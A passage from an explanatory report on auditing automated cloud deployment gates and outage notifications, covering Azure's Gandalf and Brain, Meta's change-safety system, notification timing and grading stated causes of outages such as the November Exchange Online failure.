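4. Rank the suspects. It chose the component with the highest score for timing, then reduced the score of older rollouts, which were less likely to explain new faults.
5. Judge the impact. A classifier considered how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affected, and returned "go" or "no-go". After a no-go, the deployment software stopped the rollout and the responsible team received a ticket with the evidence.

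The timing score in the second step is:

score = sum of wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

B is the number of faults in the 72 hours before the update. Pᵢ is the number after it, counted over four periods: 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and all the time so far. The weights wᵢ for these periods are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after an update count most. In this invented example, the same machines receive two updates 30 hours apart:

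| | Earlier update | Later update |
|---|---|---|
| **Faults in the 72 hours before** | 2 | 6 |
| **Faults within 1 hour after** | 3 | 30 |
| **Faults within 24 hours after** | 4 | 36 |
| **Faults within 72 hours after** | 42 | 38 |
| **Faults so far** | 42 | 38 |
| **Score (natural logarithm)** | 4.6 | 20.8 |

More faults followed the earlier update in total, but the later one has a much higher score because most of the faults began within an hour of it.

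Relying on timing can also implicate the wrong rollout. Li and colleagues describe a faulty update that deleted an important folder without causing any immediate failure. When a later update to a different component used the folder, machines failed and Gandalf attributed the failures to the later update. A reviewer who checked only whether a bad rollout was under way would have counted that pause as correct, although it stopped the wrong rollout. An auditor should therefore check whether the rollout that each pause stopped was the faulty one.

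Some faults take days to appear. Gandalf ran a quick analysis every five minutes, covering the hour before and after each update, and a slower one every hour, covering 30 days. The slower analysis was needed for cases such as an update to networking software that crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after it arrived.

### What Gandalf's scores measure

Li and colleagues report separate results for the data plane (the software on the machines that run customers' programs) and the control plane (the services that create and manage those programs).

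| | Data plane | Control plane |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| **Recall** | 100% | 99.8% |
| **Published counts** | 155 critical failures caught | 39 incidents filed, of which 2 were false alarms; 2 problems missed; more than 1,200 deployments |

The control-plane precision follows from the counts, since 37 of the 39 incidents were real (a Wilson interval of 83 to 99 per cent), but the published recall of 99.8 per cent does not. Gandalf caught 37 real problems and missed 2, so by the usual definition its recall was also 37 out of 39, or 94.9 per cent. The published figure fits a calculation that measures the 2 misses against all 1,200 decisions, and so counts every harmless rollout that Gandalf approved as a success.

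For the data plane, 100 per cent recall means that bad rollouts caused no high-impact outage during the test period. Customers care about that result, but it doesn't measure how many bad rollouts Gandalf caught. A gate that paused every rollout would have achieved it. Gandalf was also the last of four layers of protection, so if testing had already removed every dangerous change, a gate that did nothing would have achieved the same result. The definition also leaves out smaller outages and any serious outage that nobody traced to a rollout.

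Li and colleagues do not say who decided which pauses were right, but they do say that "feedback from components teams" supplied the labels for training the final classifier. If the same teams labelled the test cases, they were judging pauses of their own work, and one of the paper's case studies shows that a team can get this wrong. Gandalf stopped an update to the service that handles requests for computing resources. The team responsible said from experience that the failures were unrelated to its update, and the release manager bypassed the pause. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then investigated and found that its update was at fault. If someone had recorded the team's first answer as the label, a correct pause would have been counted as a false alarm.

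Li and colleagues also needed labels when they tested Gandalf with parts of its method switched off. They found, for example, that recall fell by 12.7 per cent without the adjustment for older rollouts. These reduced versions presumably never controlled Azure's rollouts, so the researchers could not have judged them by the absence of outages. They must have compared them with some list of bad rollouts, which the paper does not describe. If the list consisted of Gandalf's own confirmed pauses, the full system's recall would automatically have been 100 per cent.

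The paper's evaluation section gives 99.2 per cent as the share of "suspicious" rollouts that Gandalf blocked before production, but its conclusion gives the same figure for "bad" ones. The change in wording matters because pausing a suspicious rollout makes it difficult to know whether it was bad.

### Newer automated gates

Gandalf's results date from 2018 and early 2019. Microsoft wrote in 2021 that many Azure services had made it the default check on new releases, but the July 2026 post about Brain does not mention Gandalf.

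Meta published newer figures in August 2026. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change entering production and can pause or reverse it. Over one year, its false-positive rate fell from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent. The rate appears to be the share of failed checks that were false alarms, in which case precision rose from about 88 to 97 per cent.

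Meta's labels come partly from engineers' verdicts on alerts and partly from what the engineers did next, such as retrying a change the system had reversed. A retry that succeeds is good evidence that the change was harmless. A retry alone is weaker evidence, because the engineer may be overconfident. If a team abandons a harmless change, there is no sign that the alarm was false. Meta therefore had two senior engineers classify 500 randomly chosen failures, which showed that the automatic labels understated the false-positive rate by only 0.5 per cent. This is a better check than Li and colleagues report, although the two engineers also had to judge changes whose full effects nobody had seen. Meta published no figure for recall.

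Other recent evidence is mixed. *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes SCELM, which can reverse changes automatically, and reports an F1 above 95 per cent based on engineers' feedback. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) instead compared 13 automated checks with later outcomes. After a correction for testing so many at once, only two were clearly related to the outcome. Nine showed no detectable relationship, including three that had never raised an alarm.

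### Recovering the missing evidence

Engineers often find a defect in the code after a pause. A defect that explains the faults that triggered the pause is strong evidence that the pause was justified. But most large changes contain some bug, so a team that searches a paused rollout may find an unrelated one. Finding no defect is weaker evidence that the pause was a mistake. In one of Gandalf's cases, an update to a disk service exposed a compatibility bug in another component, and only in one region of France. A review of the disk service's code alone might have found nothing wrong.

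Engineers can also try to reproduce the failure in a test environment. If the same fault appears when they install the update and disappears when they remove it, the pause was probably right. If the fault doesn't appear, the test may have lacked the necessary hardware, traffic or time. The networking update that crashed machines after 24 hours, for example, would have passed a one-afternoon test. KL and colleagues note that scale, hardware and the load on other services are hard to reproduce.

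The machines that received the update before the pause provide more direct evidence. Release engineers compare the small first group to receive a change, called a canary, with similar machines still running the old version. Both groups have the same busy mornings and quiet weekends, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the update. *FIRE* (2026) lists several systems that make such comparisons, including Gandalf and Google's Canary Analysis Service.

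Suppose 12 of 200 updated machines fail, compared with 3 of 200 similar machines without the update. The failure rates are 6 and 1.5 per cent, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. If the next stage contained 10,000 machines, the pause prevented about 450 failures. The 95 per cent range is wide, about 80 to 820, because the estimate is based on only 15 failures.

This estimate assumes that the next 10,000 machines resemble the first 200, and that the update affects only the machines that receive it. An update that floods a shared database with requests will slow down machines with and without the update, so comparing them will show little difference. The auditor should check dependencies as well as the updated machines. Meta's system does this automatically for services that past data has linked to the one being changed.

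Auditors can also see the outcome when engineers override a pause, because the rollout continues. But engineers override the pauses they believe are wrong, so these outcomes are weak evidence about the other pauses. If 2 of 40 overridden rollouts cause harm, auditors cannot conclude that 5 per cent of all paused rollouts would have caused harm.

Differences in leniency between engineers can help reduce this bias. *The Selective Labels Problem* and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) both use such differences between decision-makers. Suppose doubtful pauses reach on-call engineers more or less at random, and one engineer overrides 40 per cent while another overrides 10 per cent. The lenient engineer's cases then include outcomes that nobody would have seen if the strict engineer had kept those rollouts paused. But each team at a cloud provider usually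 decides about its own service, so the cases are not random. Engineers may also know things that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in this situation the data may give only a range of possible results.

When none of these methods settles a case, reviewers can still give an opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar problem in medicine, where doctors can observe recovery only in some patients, depending on treatment decisions. It evaluates cases whose outcomes are certain separately from those that depend on experts' guesses. An audit of pauses should do the same, so that readers can see how much of the score depends on opinion.

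### Releasing a few doubtful pauses at random

The remaining option is to let some paused rollouts continue and see what happens. Azure already releases changes in stages to limit the harm that a bad one can do, as Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* explains. A provider can therefore release a doubtful rollout to just one more small stage. The provider must select these rollouts at random, because if engineers chose them, the sample would have the same bias as overrides.

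Suppose a system paused 200 rollouts. Engineers confirmed a relevant defect in 150 and found none in the other 50. The provider then released 10 of those 50 at random, and 2 caused harm.

| | Pauses | Harmful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect confirmed** | 150 | 150 |
| **No defect found, released** | 10 | 2 |
| **No defect found, not released** | 40 | 8 (estimated) |
| **Total** | 200 | 160 |

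Estimated precision is 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent. A Wilson interval for 2 out of 10 runs from 6 to 51 per cent, so between about 3 and 25 of the 50 doubtful rollouts were harmful, and precision is between about 76 and 88 per cent.

Without the releases, the auditor could only calculate the result twice, first assuming that none of the 50 was harmful and then that all of them were, which gives a range of 75 to 100 per cent. D'Amour describes this way of setting limits. The ten releases rule out most of the upper half of that range. Releasing 25 rollouts, with harm in 5, would have narrowed the range to about 77 to 85 per cent, but three more harmful rollouts would have gone ahead.

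The calculation also assumes that all 150 confirmed defects would have caused harm. If only nine in ten would have, precision falls to about 73 per cent, which is below the bottom of the calculated range. The auditor should therefore check a sample of the confirmed cases too, by comparing updated and non-updated machines. The releases also tend to undercount harmful rollouts, because a rollout that does no harm in one small stage may still fail at full scale or several days later.

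Deliberately continuing a suspicious rollout is hard to justify where it could hurt customers. Most of the rollouts that are continued should go only to machines that run tests or the provider's own work. This may cover many cases, since nearly all of Gandalf's pauses came before production, but customers in one of its pre-production stages did report problems. If a rollout has to include customers, they should have agreed in advance to receive early updates. Engineers should watch the rollout, set an error limit that stops it automatically, and have a tested way to reverse it.

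A rollout should never enter the draw if it could delete data, weaken security or damage hardware, if engineers cannot quickly reverse it, or if it is already harming customers. The results therefore do not apply to such rollouts. If 15 of the 50 doubtful rollouts were too dangerous to release, and the same 10 releases came from the other 35, the range for precision would widen to about 76 to 91 per cent, because anywhere from none to all of the 15 might have been harmful.

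### What a wrong pause costs

Each false alarm at Meta held up or reversed a rollout, lengthened the queue behind it and left more services partly updated, according to KL and colleagues. False alarms also took up on-call engineers' time. The engineers stopped investigating alarms from checks that were usually wrong, and sometimes asked for those checks to be deleted.

Pausing a rollout does the most harm when the rollout contains a fix. In early 2018, Azure had to protect millions of machines against Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in processors. Li and colleagues explain that Microsoft adjusted Gandalf to catch almost every problem with the update and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to investigate them all. This was sensible if the investigations were quick, since machines remained vulnerable while they waited for the update. The paper does not report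 how long the false alarms delayed it. If a six-hour pause left two million machines without the fix, it would add 500,000 machine-days of exposure.

The rule for choosing a declaration threshold also works for pauses. Delay does more damage when a rollout fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, so the system should require a higher probability that the rollout will cause harm before pausing it. The damage from waiting also grows by the hour, so a pause that was reasonable at 10:00 may no longer be reasonable at 16:00 if nobody has found anything wrong.

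An auditor should report both the number and the length of wrong pauses, and list paused security fixes separately. Ten wrong pauses of five minutes may matter less than one that lasts a weekend. To judge the system fairly, the auditor should compare it with what the provider would do without it. Before Gandalf, teams cleared suspicious alerts through long email exchanges. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf cut deployment time across Azure by more than half, even with its false alarms.

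### Auditing the decision to resume

Brain's pause lasts "while the determination is true", so the determination that stops a rollout also controls when it resumes. This could cause a loop. Suppose an update makes machines fail as they restart. The pause stops the restarts and the errors fall. If the system then classifies the region as healthy, the rollout resumes and the errors return. Microsoft does not say whether a rollout requires anything besides improved health before it can resume.

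For each resumed rollout, an auditor should find out what changed after the pause. Engineers may have fixed the update, traced the errors to another cause, or decided to accept the risk. If the record shows only that errors fell, the auditor should check whether they fell on machines that already had the update and were still in normal use. If the updated machines were idle or had stopped sending telemetry, the fall is not evidence that the update is safe.

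The auditor should also confirm that the checks behind the decision ran. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate that passed in 48 seconds even though two of its checks never ran, because a database they needed was not ready. The gate treated the absence of failures as success. In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, the software likewise recorded skipped checks as passes. Across four runs, it skipped checks on about 16 per cent of broken builds (finished versions of a program) but on at most 0.3 per cent of acceptable ones. It often skipped a check because of the fault that the check should have caught. A gate should therefore record "did not run" separately from "passed", and keep the rollout paused when an essential check has not run.

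The speed of the restart also matters. On 30 September 2026, gateway updates overloaded Azure's control service after resuming in bulk when a pause expired. An auditor can check whether a resumed rollout returns to small stages or speeds up to recover the delay, and whether several paused rollouts can restart together.

Decisions to resume are easier to score than pauses because their outcomes are visible. If 60 rollouts resume unchanged and 6 then cause harm, 10 per cent of those decisions were premature. The auditor should follow each rollout for at least 72 hours, because some of Gandalf's faults appeared late, and should separately measure how long harmless rollouts stayed paused after the evidence showed they were safe. Rollouts that engineers repaired before resuming belong in a separate group, because their success doesn't show whether the original version would have caused harm.

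## Checking customer notifications: recipients, timing and wording

A wrong pause mostly wastes the time of the provider's engineers, but a wrong notification misleads customers, who use notices to decide whether to search their own software for a fault, move their work to another region, or wait. A notification indicates who is affected, when the problem started, and what is wrong. An auditor should check each of these separately, because a notice can reach the right customers and still give the wrong start time or explanation.

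### Who received the notice

Suppose an outage affects 1,000 customers. The system notifies 1,200 customers, of whom 900 are affected.

| | Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Notified** | 900 | 300 |
| **Not notified** | 100 | Everyone else |

Precision is 900 out of 1,200, or 75 per cent, and recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. An audit needs both figures, because a provider could reach 100 per cent recall by writing to every customer.

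In a single outage, failing to notify an affected customer is usually worse than notifying an unaffected one. Kubba wrote in 2020 that customers who hear nothing are left asking "Is it me or is it Azure?" and may waste time troubleshooting their own systems. All 100 missed customers are in that position. The 300 who receive a false notice lose a few minutes, unless their own software has failed at the same time. If that is true of 2 per cent of them, six customers may blame Azure and leave their own fault unrepaired. Customers who keep receiving irrelevant notices will also stop reading them.

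The figures also depend on how the auditor defines "affected". Suppose 200 of the 300 had machines in the failing region but sent no requests during the outage. If the auditor counts them as affected, precision and recall both rise to 92 per cent. It is better to label these customers "exposed" and publish the results with and without them. Azure also sends alerts about single resources, and Kubba explains that a customer can trigger one by restarting a virtual machine from inside it. Such an alert does not report an Azure outage, so it belongs in a separate count.

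The customers a notification misses are often those who depend on the failed component indirectly. On 2 February 2026, an automated policy blocked access to storage holding small programs that virtual machines need during setup. Microsoft's review lists GitHub Actions, which runs software developers' automated jobs, among the services that failed as a result. A recipient list limited to customers with virtual machines would have left out people who used only GitHub Actions. A list based on a single incident ticket can also miss customers, because one outage can involve many incidents. *Assess and Summarize*, the paper on Microsoft's Oasis system, reports an average of 9.36 related incidents per outage across more than 6,000 Microsoft outages.

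An auditor can look for this by calculating recall separately for direct and indirect users. If the system notified 780 of 800 direct users and 120 of 200 indirect users, its overall recall would be 90 per cent, but its recall for indirect users would be only 60 per cent.

Customers may not see the notices they are sent. Azure delivers targeted notices through Service Health, a part of its portal that can also forward them by email or text message. Microsoft reports that only 20 to 30 per cent of subscriptions actively use it. If a quarter of the 900 correctly notified customers used Service Health, and nobody else saw the notice, it would have reached 225 of the 1,000 affected. The monitoring system did not cause that gap, but a provider that publishes only the number of notices sent will overstate how many customers it informed.

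### When the clock starts

The Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025 shows how much the measured notification delay depends on its starting point. tartieret's *Tell HN* (2025), a Hacker News discussion, preserves a copy of Microsoft's preliminary review of the outage, which affected Azure's content delivery network. Customers began to lose service at 15:45 UTC, and engineers started investigating at 16:04, after monitoring alerts. Microsoft posted on its public status page at 16:18, which was 33 minutes after customers began to lose service and 14 minutes after the investigation started. It sent targeted notices at 16:20.

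ITPro, using Microsoft's status page, reported that the Azure Front Door outage began at around 15:45. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025), by a company that monitors internet services from outside, also puts the first failures at around 15:45. But Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a customer notice that links to Microsoft's full review, gives 15:41, and Microsoft's own notices during the outage gave about 16:00.

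| Starting point | Time (UTC) | Minutes until status page | Minutes until targeted notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer impact, according to Cambrionix** | 15:41 | 37 | 39 |
| **Customer impact, preliminary review** | 15:45 | 33 | 35 |
| **Start time in Microsoft's notices** | About 16:00 | About 18 | About 20 |
| **Investigation begins after alerts** | 16:04 | 14 | 16 |

The targeted notices went out 35 minutes after impact, according to the preliminary times, but only 16 minutes after the investigation began at 16:04. The alerts may have fired slightly earlier, which would make the delay from the first alert longer than 16 minutes.

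Kubba's goal in 2020 was to notify all affected subscriptions within 15 minutes of the start of impact. That is the right starting point for customers, because it is when their software begins to fail. The delay from the alert is still worth publishing, since it separates slow communication from slow detection. Gremlin, which sells reliability tests, claims in *Reliability lessons from the 2025 Microsoft Azure Front Door outage* that Microsoft responded within 7 minutes of impact, compared with 19 in the preliminary review. If impact began at 15:41, Microsoft would have responded by 15:48, at least 32 minutes before the targeted notices. Most of the delay would then have come from communication, whereas slightly more of it came from detection according to the preliminary times. Neither company explains where its figure came from, so an auditor should check both against the final review.

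"The alert" can refer to more than one moment in an incident. On 22 December 2025, a Microsoft service that controls administrators' access rights began to fail at 08:05. A low volume of errors triggered automated alerts at 08:26, and another alert at 13:03 led to a full incident response. A notice sent at 13:10 would have come seven minutes after the later alert but more than five hours after the first failures.

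This ambiguity makes one of Microsoft's main claims hard to interpret. In a blog post about outage communication, Microsoft wrote that 90 per cent of Azure services deliver alerts within 10 minutes and that the rest are guaranteed to do so within 60. It credited Brain with automating the first notices. The percentage counts services, not outages or customers. Suppose 90 services meet the 10-minute limit and have one outage each, while 10 slower services miss it and have nine outages each. Ninety per cent of services would meet the limit, but half of the 180 outages would produce a late notice.

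The post does not specify when the 10 minutes begin. In the two incidents of late September 2026, monitoring took 13 and 14 minutes to detect a problem, so an alert that relied on it could not have reached customers within 10 minutes of impact. Microsoft's reviews of those incidents list no notification times, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. For an earlier Front Door outage, on 9 October 2025, a copy of Microsoft's review, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), lists impact at 07:50, detection at 08:13 and the first communication at 10:01. Customers were therefore first notified 131 minutes after impact and 108 minutes after detection. If the 60-minute guarantee already applied, Microsoft missed it whether the period began at impact or at detection.

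A prompt notice can also contain too little information to help. The first public notice on 29 October mentioned only trouble reaching the Azure portal. Microsoft first named Front Door at 16:57, which was 72 minutes after the impact began, according to the preliminary times. One customer complained in the Hacker News discussion that an alert they received an hour into the outage still mentioned only the portal. An auditor should therefore measure the delay until the first notice and, separately, the delay until the first notice that identifies the right service and region.

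Auditors also need to time notices separately for each customer. The gateway failures of 30 September 2026 reached different regions at different times, and Microsoft warns that the impact times in its reviews are "not specific to any individual customer". A notice at 21:00 could be half an hour late in one region and early in another. Auditors must also count affected customers who never receive a notice, just as they count outages that the system never declares. If 600 of 1,000 affected customers received a notice within 15 minutes and 100 never received one, the on-time share is 60 per cent. Counting only the 900 who were notified would give 67 per cent.

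Microsoft's July 2026 post about Brain doesn't give the figures needed for such a calculation. Microsoft writes that it automatically notified customers of "a substantial majority of Brain-integrated outages" in the past year, and that this was materially faster than issuing notices manually. The first claim covers only outages integrated with Brain. The second may compare easy cases with hard ones. For example, automatic notices for obvious failures might take 8 minutes and manual notices for obscure ones 40. That 32-minute difference would overstate the time saved if engineers used to announce the obvious failures in 12 minutes, since automation would then save only 4. A fair comparison would match outages of similar size and type from before and after the change.

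### Checking the notice sentence by sentence

Brain's determination passes to a communication system, which drafts the notice, so errors can enter during the writing even when the determination is right. An auditor needs the determination, its supporting evidence and the notice exactly as customers received it. The check then has five steps:

1. Split each sentence into separate statements.
2. Find the part of the determination or evidence that supports each statement, using only what the system had when it sent the notice.
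3. List the services, regions, symptoms and times in the determination, and look for any that the notice omits.
4. Compare the certainty of the wording with the strength of the evidence.
5. Look at later determinations and check whether the provider corrected any statement that turned out to be wrong.

A notification might say, "A software update has caused errors for all customers in this region since 10:07." This sentence makes four claims, about the cause, the customers affected, the region and the start time. "Has caused" is too certain if the determination listed the update as the probable cause. "All" is unsupported if the evidence showed errors for 40 per cent of customers. The region is correct in this example. The time is wrong if the errors began at 10:03 and the system declared the outage at 10:07.

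Nobody outside Microsoft can compare the notices of 29 October with a determination, and Microsoft has not disclosed whether Brain helped write them. But the Hacker News discussion includes their text, so outsiders can compare it with later accounts.

| Notice (UTC) | Statement | Later account | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16:18** | Customers may have trouble reaching the portal. | Many other services had also failed. | Omission |
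| **16:35** | "DNS issues" began at about 16:00. | Impact began at 15:45, and the DNS failures were an effect. | Unsupported cause and wrong start time |
| **16:57** | Microsoft has moved the portal off Front Door. | The review dates this to 17:26. | Too much certainty |
| **17:17** | Microsoft suspects a configuration change. | The review confirms it. | None |
| **19:57** | Microsoft expects recovery by 23:20. | Recovery came at 00:05. | Estimate 45 minutes too early |

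DNS translates website names into network addresses. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), Microsoft's account of the lessons from the outage, explains that crashes on Front Door's servers disrupted DNS. The 16:35 notice was therefore misleading, but engineers may have had good reason to suspect DNS at the time. Only the decision record could show whether the notice went beyond the evidence. The 16:57 notice can also be read more charitably, since engineers may have begun moving the portal by then and finished at 17:26.

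An auditor can test whether words such as "suspected" and "confirmed" reflect a real difference in reliability by grouping notices by wording and counting how often later investigations support the stated cause. If 35 of 50 suspected causes and 48 of 50 confirmed ones prove correct, customers can rely on the distinction, but they can't if both groups are right equally often.

A vague notice such as "Customers may experience issues" is almost impossible to contradict because it is true in nearly any outage. A score that counted only false statements would favour the least informative notices, so the auditor should also count omissions of facts the system knew at the time. Kubba wrote that Microsoft generally avoids speculation because customers make business decisions based on its updates. Leaving an unknown cause out of an early notice is consistent with that policy.

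### Whether corrections reach the same people

At 16:57, Microsoft changed its explanation from DNS to Front Door without saying that its previous notice had been wrong. Eight minutes earlier, the University of Wisconsin–Madison had copied the DNS explanation into an announcement for its own users, *Azure Portal Access Issues* (2025). The university later added Microsoft's recovery time and marked the incident resolved, but kept the DNS explanation. Microsoft's updates gave the wrong start time, 16:00, for even longer. It still appeared in Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025), a status page that reposted the updates, after Microsoft had confirmed the configuration change. A customer whose software failed at 15:50 could have concluded that the first ten minutes were its own fault.

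Explanations can change long after an outage ends. In its preliminary review, Microsoft blamed a software defect that let the faulty change bypass safety checks. In December, Tiwari and colleagues wrote that the change had passed every check because the servers crashed later, during a delayed clean-up step. Customers who read only the first version would have learned to prevent bypasses, even though the checks themselves had missed the danger.

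An auditor should therefore measure how many recipients of a wrong statement also received the correction, and how long it took to reach them. In the earlier example, the system notified 1,200 customers, 300 of them wrongly. If it sends later updates only to the 900 affected customers, the other 300 never learn that their notice was a mistake. They need the correction most, because some may still be blaming Azure for faults in their own systems. Customers can also miss corrections when a provider combines incidents. Microsoft first announced a follow-on failure of 3 February 2026 under a separate tracking number, then covered it in the review of the previous day's outage. The auditor should check that customers following the old number received that review.

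### Summaries that copy earlier notices

Microsoft's *AI-generated summary and timeline (Preview)* describes another source of machine-written text for Azure customers. A button in Service Health produces a short account of an outage, including the affected services and regions, start time, expected recovery, severity, causes and workarounds. A separate timeline covers the incident from detection to the post-incident review, and takes its descriptions from the updates Microsoft has already sent. Microsoft warns that the "AI-generated content may be incorrect".

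If such a tool had summarised the public notices at 16:40 on 29 October, an accurate summary would have repeated both the DNS explanation and the 16:00 start. A customer comparing the summary with the notices would have found that they agreed, for the same reason that Brain's downstream systems agree with one another.

Similarly, the AI-generated summary in IsDown's record of the July 2026 outage in West US repeats the site's mistaken duration of 44 minutes, so the error was probably there before the model wrote the summary.

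An auditor should compare the summary with the notices, and the notices with ground truth, to separate errors copied from the notices from those the summariser introduced. The auditor can also test the summariser with a sequence in which a later notice contradicts an earlier one, and see which version appears in the summary. Each summary should be saved with the time and the notices available then, because a summary generated an hour later may differ. Microsoft provides an icon for copying the summary to share with colleagues, so the auditor should check whether the warning is copied too.

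Microsoft publishes no error rate alongside its warning, and common research scores are a poor substitute. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on causes and remedies in cloud incident reports, found that they often left out critical technical details, used vague wording and invented plausible causes. In one case, a model identified file uploads as the failing function but attributed the failure to a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem, when the true cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. The answer still scored highly on two standard measures of shared wording because it repeated words such as "users" and "file upload" and stock phrases about how the incident ended.

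Having people check individual statements against the evidence would give a more informative error rate. The result should include both the share of statements that are wrong and the share of summaries with at least one error. If 2 per cent of statements are wrong and each summary contains 12, about one summary in five will contain an error, assuming errors occur independently. The auditor should list wrong start times, regions and instructions separately from minor slips, because customers act on those details.

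## Checking whether the stated cause is correct

A customer notice that repeats a determination word for word can still mislead, because the determination may name the wrong cause. In November 2026, Microsoft gave customers four explanations of one outage in about a day, and its final account differed from all of them. To grade such explanations, an auditor has to establish what caused the failure, which is difficult when there are several causes, and decide how much credit to give an explanation that is partly right.

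### When a failure has several causes

On 12 November, most customers of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Customers connect to their mailboxes through a large group of servers called a gateway. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version of 20 November, attributes the outage to a dormant Windows defect on those servers, which was exposed by a combination of three conditions. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds details from Charles Lamanna, the executive who publicly explained the outage.

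| Role | Question for the auditor | The November outage |
|---|---|---|
| **Underlying defect** | What was already wrong? | A fix that Microsoft began installing in July could make busy gateway servers stop responding, especially newer ones with many processor cores. |
| **Trigger** | What exposed the defect that day? | Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateway, nearly 14% of its capacity was out of service, and US traffic was at its peak. |
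| **Spread** | Why did the failure grow? | Traffic from failed servers moved to the remaining ones, which then failed too. The barriers between regions did not hold. |
| **Slow recovery** | Why did it last so long? | Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, and the usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old. |

An auditor can test whether something was a cause by asking whether the outage would still have happened without it. According to Microsoft, the three conditions would not have disrupted the service without the defect. The defect alone was not enough either, since the July fix ran for more than three months without trouble. A monitoring system that named only the fix, or only the Teams traffic, would have been partly right. Without the weakness in the rollback tools, the outage would have been shorter but would still have occurred, so a system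 that gave that weakness as the reason the outage began would be wrong.

It is less certain that all three conditions were necessary. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Lamanna as saying that the missing capacity had no impact on its own, but the Teams traffic and the US peak might have been enough without it. Engineers could check by load-testing servers of the newer type and removing one condition at a time. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft's original load tests missed the defect because they used weaker machines and different traffic.

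Even the official answer can change. On 16 November Lamanna attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, and four days later the final report attributed it to planned maintenance. The two accounts may be compatible, for example if engineers had scheduled repairs after a fault. But a system that had named maintenance as the cause would have been marked wrong under the first account and right under the second. An auditor should record which version of a review they used for grading, and regrade the affected cases if a later version differs.

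### Four marks instead of one

A stated cause can name the right server and the wrong fault, or the right fault and the wrong consequences. A single mark for "correct" hides these differences, so it is better to give four:

| | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Names the component where the fault began | Names the right group of machines but the wrong component | Names the wrong place, or none |
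| **Type** | Names the right kind of fault, such as a software defect | Names a broader or related kind | Names the wrong kind, or only a symptom |
| **Mechanism** | Explains how the fault led to customers' errors | Gets part of the chain right | Gets the chain wrong, or gives none |
| **Evidence** | Cites observations that support the chain and count against the main alternative | Cites observations that support part of it | Cites nothing relevant |

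In the earlier example of a coincidence, a network link failed just as a rollout arrived. If the system reported that the rollout had overloaded and broken the link, it would earn full marks for location, because the link did fail. It would earn 1 for mechanism, because the broken link caused the customers' errors but the rollout did not break the link. The incident would reach the right team, which might then waste an hour reversing a harmless rollout.

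The auditor should publish the four marks separately, because providers whose systems get the same total may need to fix different things. A total of 4 out of 8 could belong to a system that always finds the right component and fault but can't explain the failure, or to one that explains failures well but wrongly names a neighbouring component as the cause.

Location and type should refer to the underlying defect, and the auditor should note separately any triggers the system identified. A system that lists ten possible causes will often include the right one, so the auditor should score the cause the system ranks highest and report separately how often the right cause appears anywhere in the list.

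### Grading Microsoft's explanations of the November outage

Microsoft's changing explanations are good practice material because the company issued them while engineers were still investigating and later published a detailed account. There is no evidence that a machine wrote these company statements. Microsoft's statement that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" is about what caused the outage, not how the notices were written.

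The marks below compare each explanation with the final report. The evidence mark covers only what Microsoft offered publicly at the time.

| Issued | Stated cause | Location | Type | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12 November** | High load is probably contributing to the errors. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Later that day** | Servers are failing health checks and dropping out. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
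| **By 13 November** | The process that sets up secure connections is overwhelmed. | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **13 November** | An earlier network capacity upgrade introduced a problem, which a recent change exposed. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **16 November** | The July fix failed under shifted Teams traffic and reduced capacity. | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Microsoft was cautious in blaming load. Its notice, reproduced in Engadget's *Multiple Microsoft 365 services are experiencing an outage*, called high load "likely contributing" and said the company was still looking into an increase in one type of traffic. The load was real and made matters worse, so the explanation earns credit for mechanism. The summary of a Fox Business article, Casiano (2026), in *Microsoft 365 hit by multi-region connectivity issues amid elevated infrastructure load*, was less cautious, reporting that Microsoft had confirmed the infrastructure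 issue was "behind" the errors.

According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft had established by 19:20 UTC that traffic had not surged and that too few servers were available. It was reasonable to suspect a surge before then. A notice blaming a surge an hour later would have contradicted what the company already knew, and an auditor should mark it more harshly than an earlier notice with the same wording.

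Failed health checks were a better explanation than high load, because the loss of servers had caused the high load, but a failed check is still only a symptom. Hindustan Times' *Failed health check, elevated load, server restart* quotes Microsoft as saying it was testing a fix for a problem that made servers "fail automated health checks and become unavailable". Microsoft then identified the component that processes the checks as the problem and bypassed it. iTnews' *Microsoft users caught up in global M365 outage* reports that the bypass brought some servers back at around 21:00 UTC but did not restore the service, and that servers returned to use could stop responding again when they received traffic.

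That result was evidence against the explanation. If the health-check component had been the underlying fault, bypassing it should have kept the servers working. Engineers began to reverse the July change at 07:20 the next morning, about ten hours after the bypass. A failed repair is often the best test of a suspected cause during an outage, so an auditor should check whether a monitoring system becomes less confident in a cause after a repair based on it fails.

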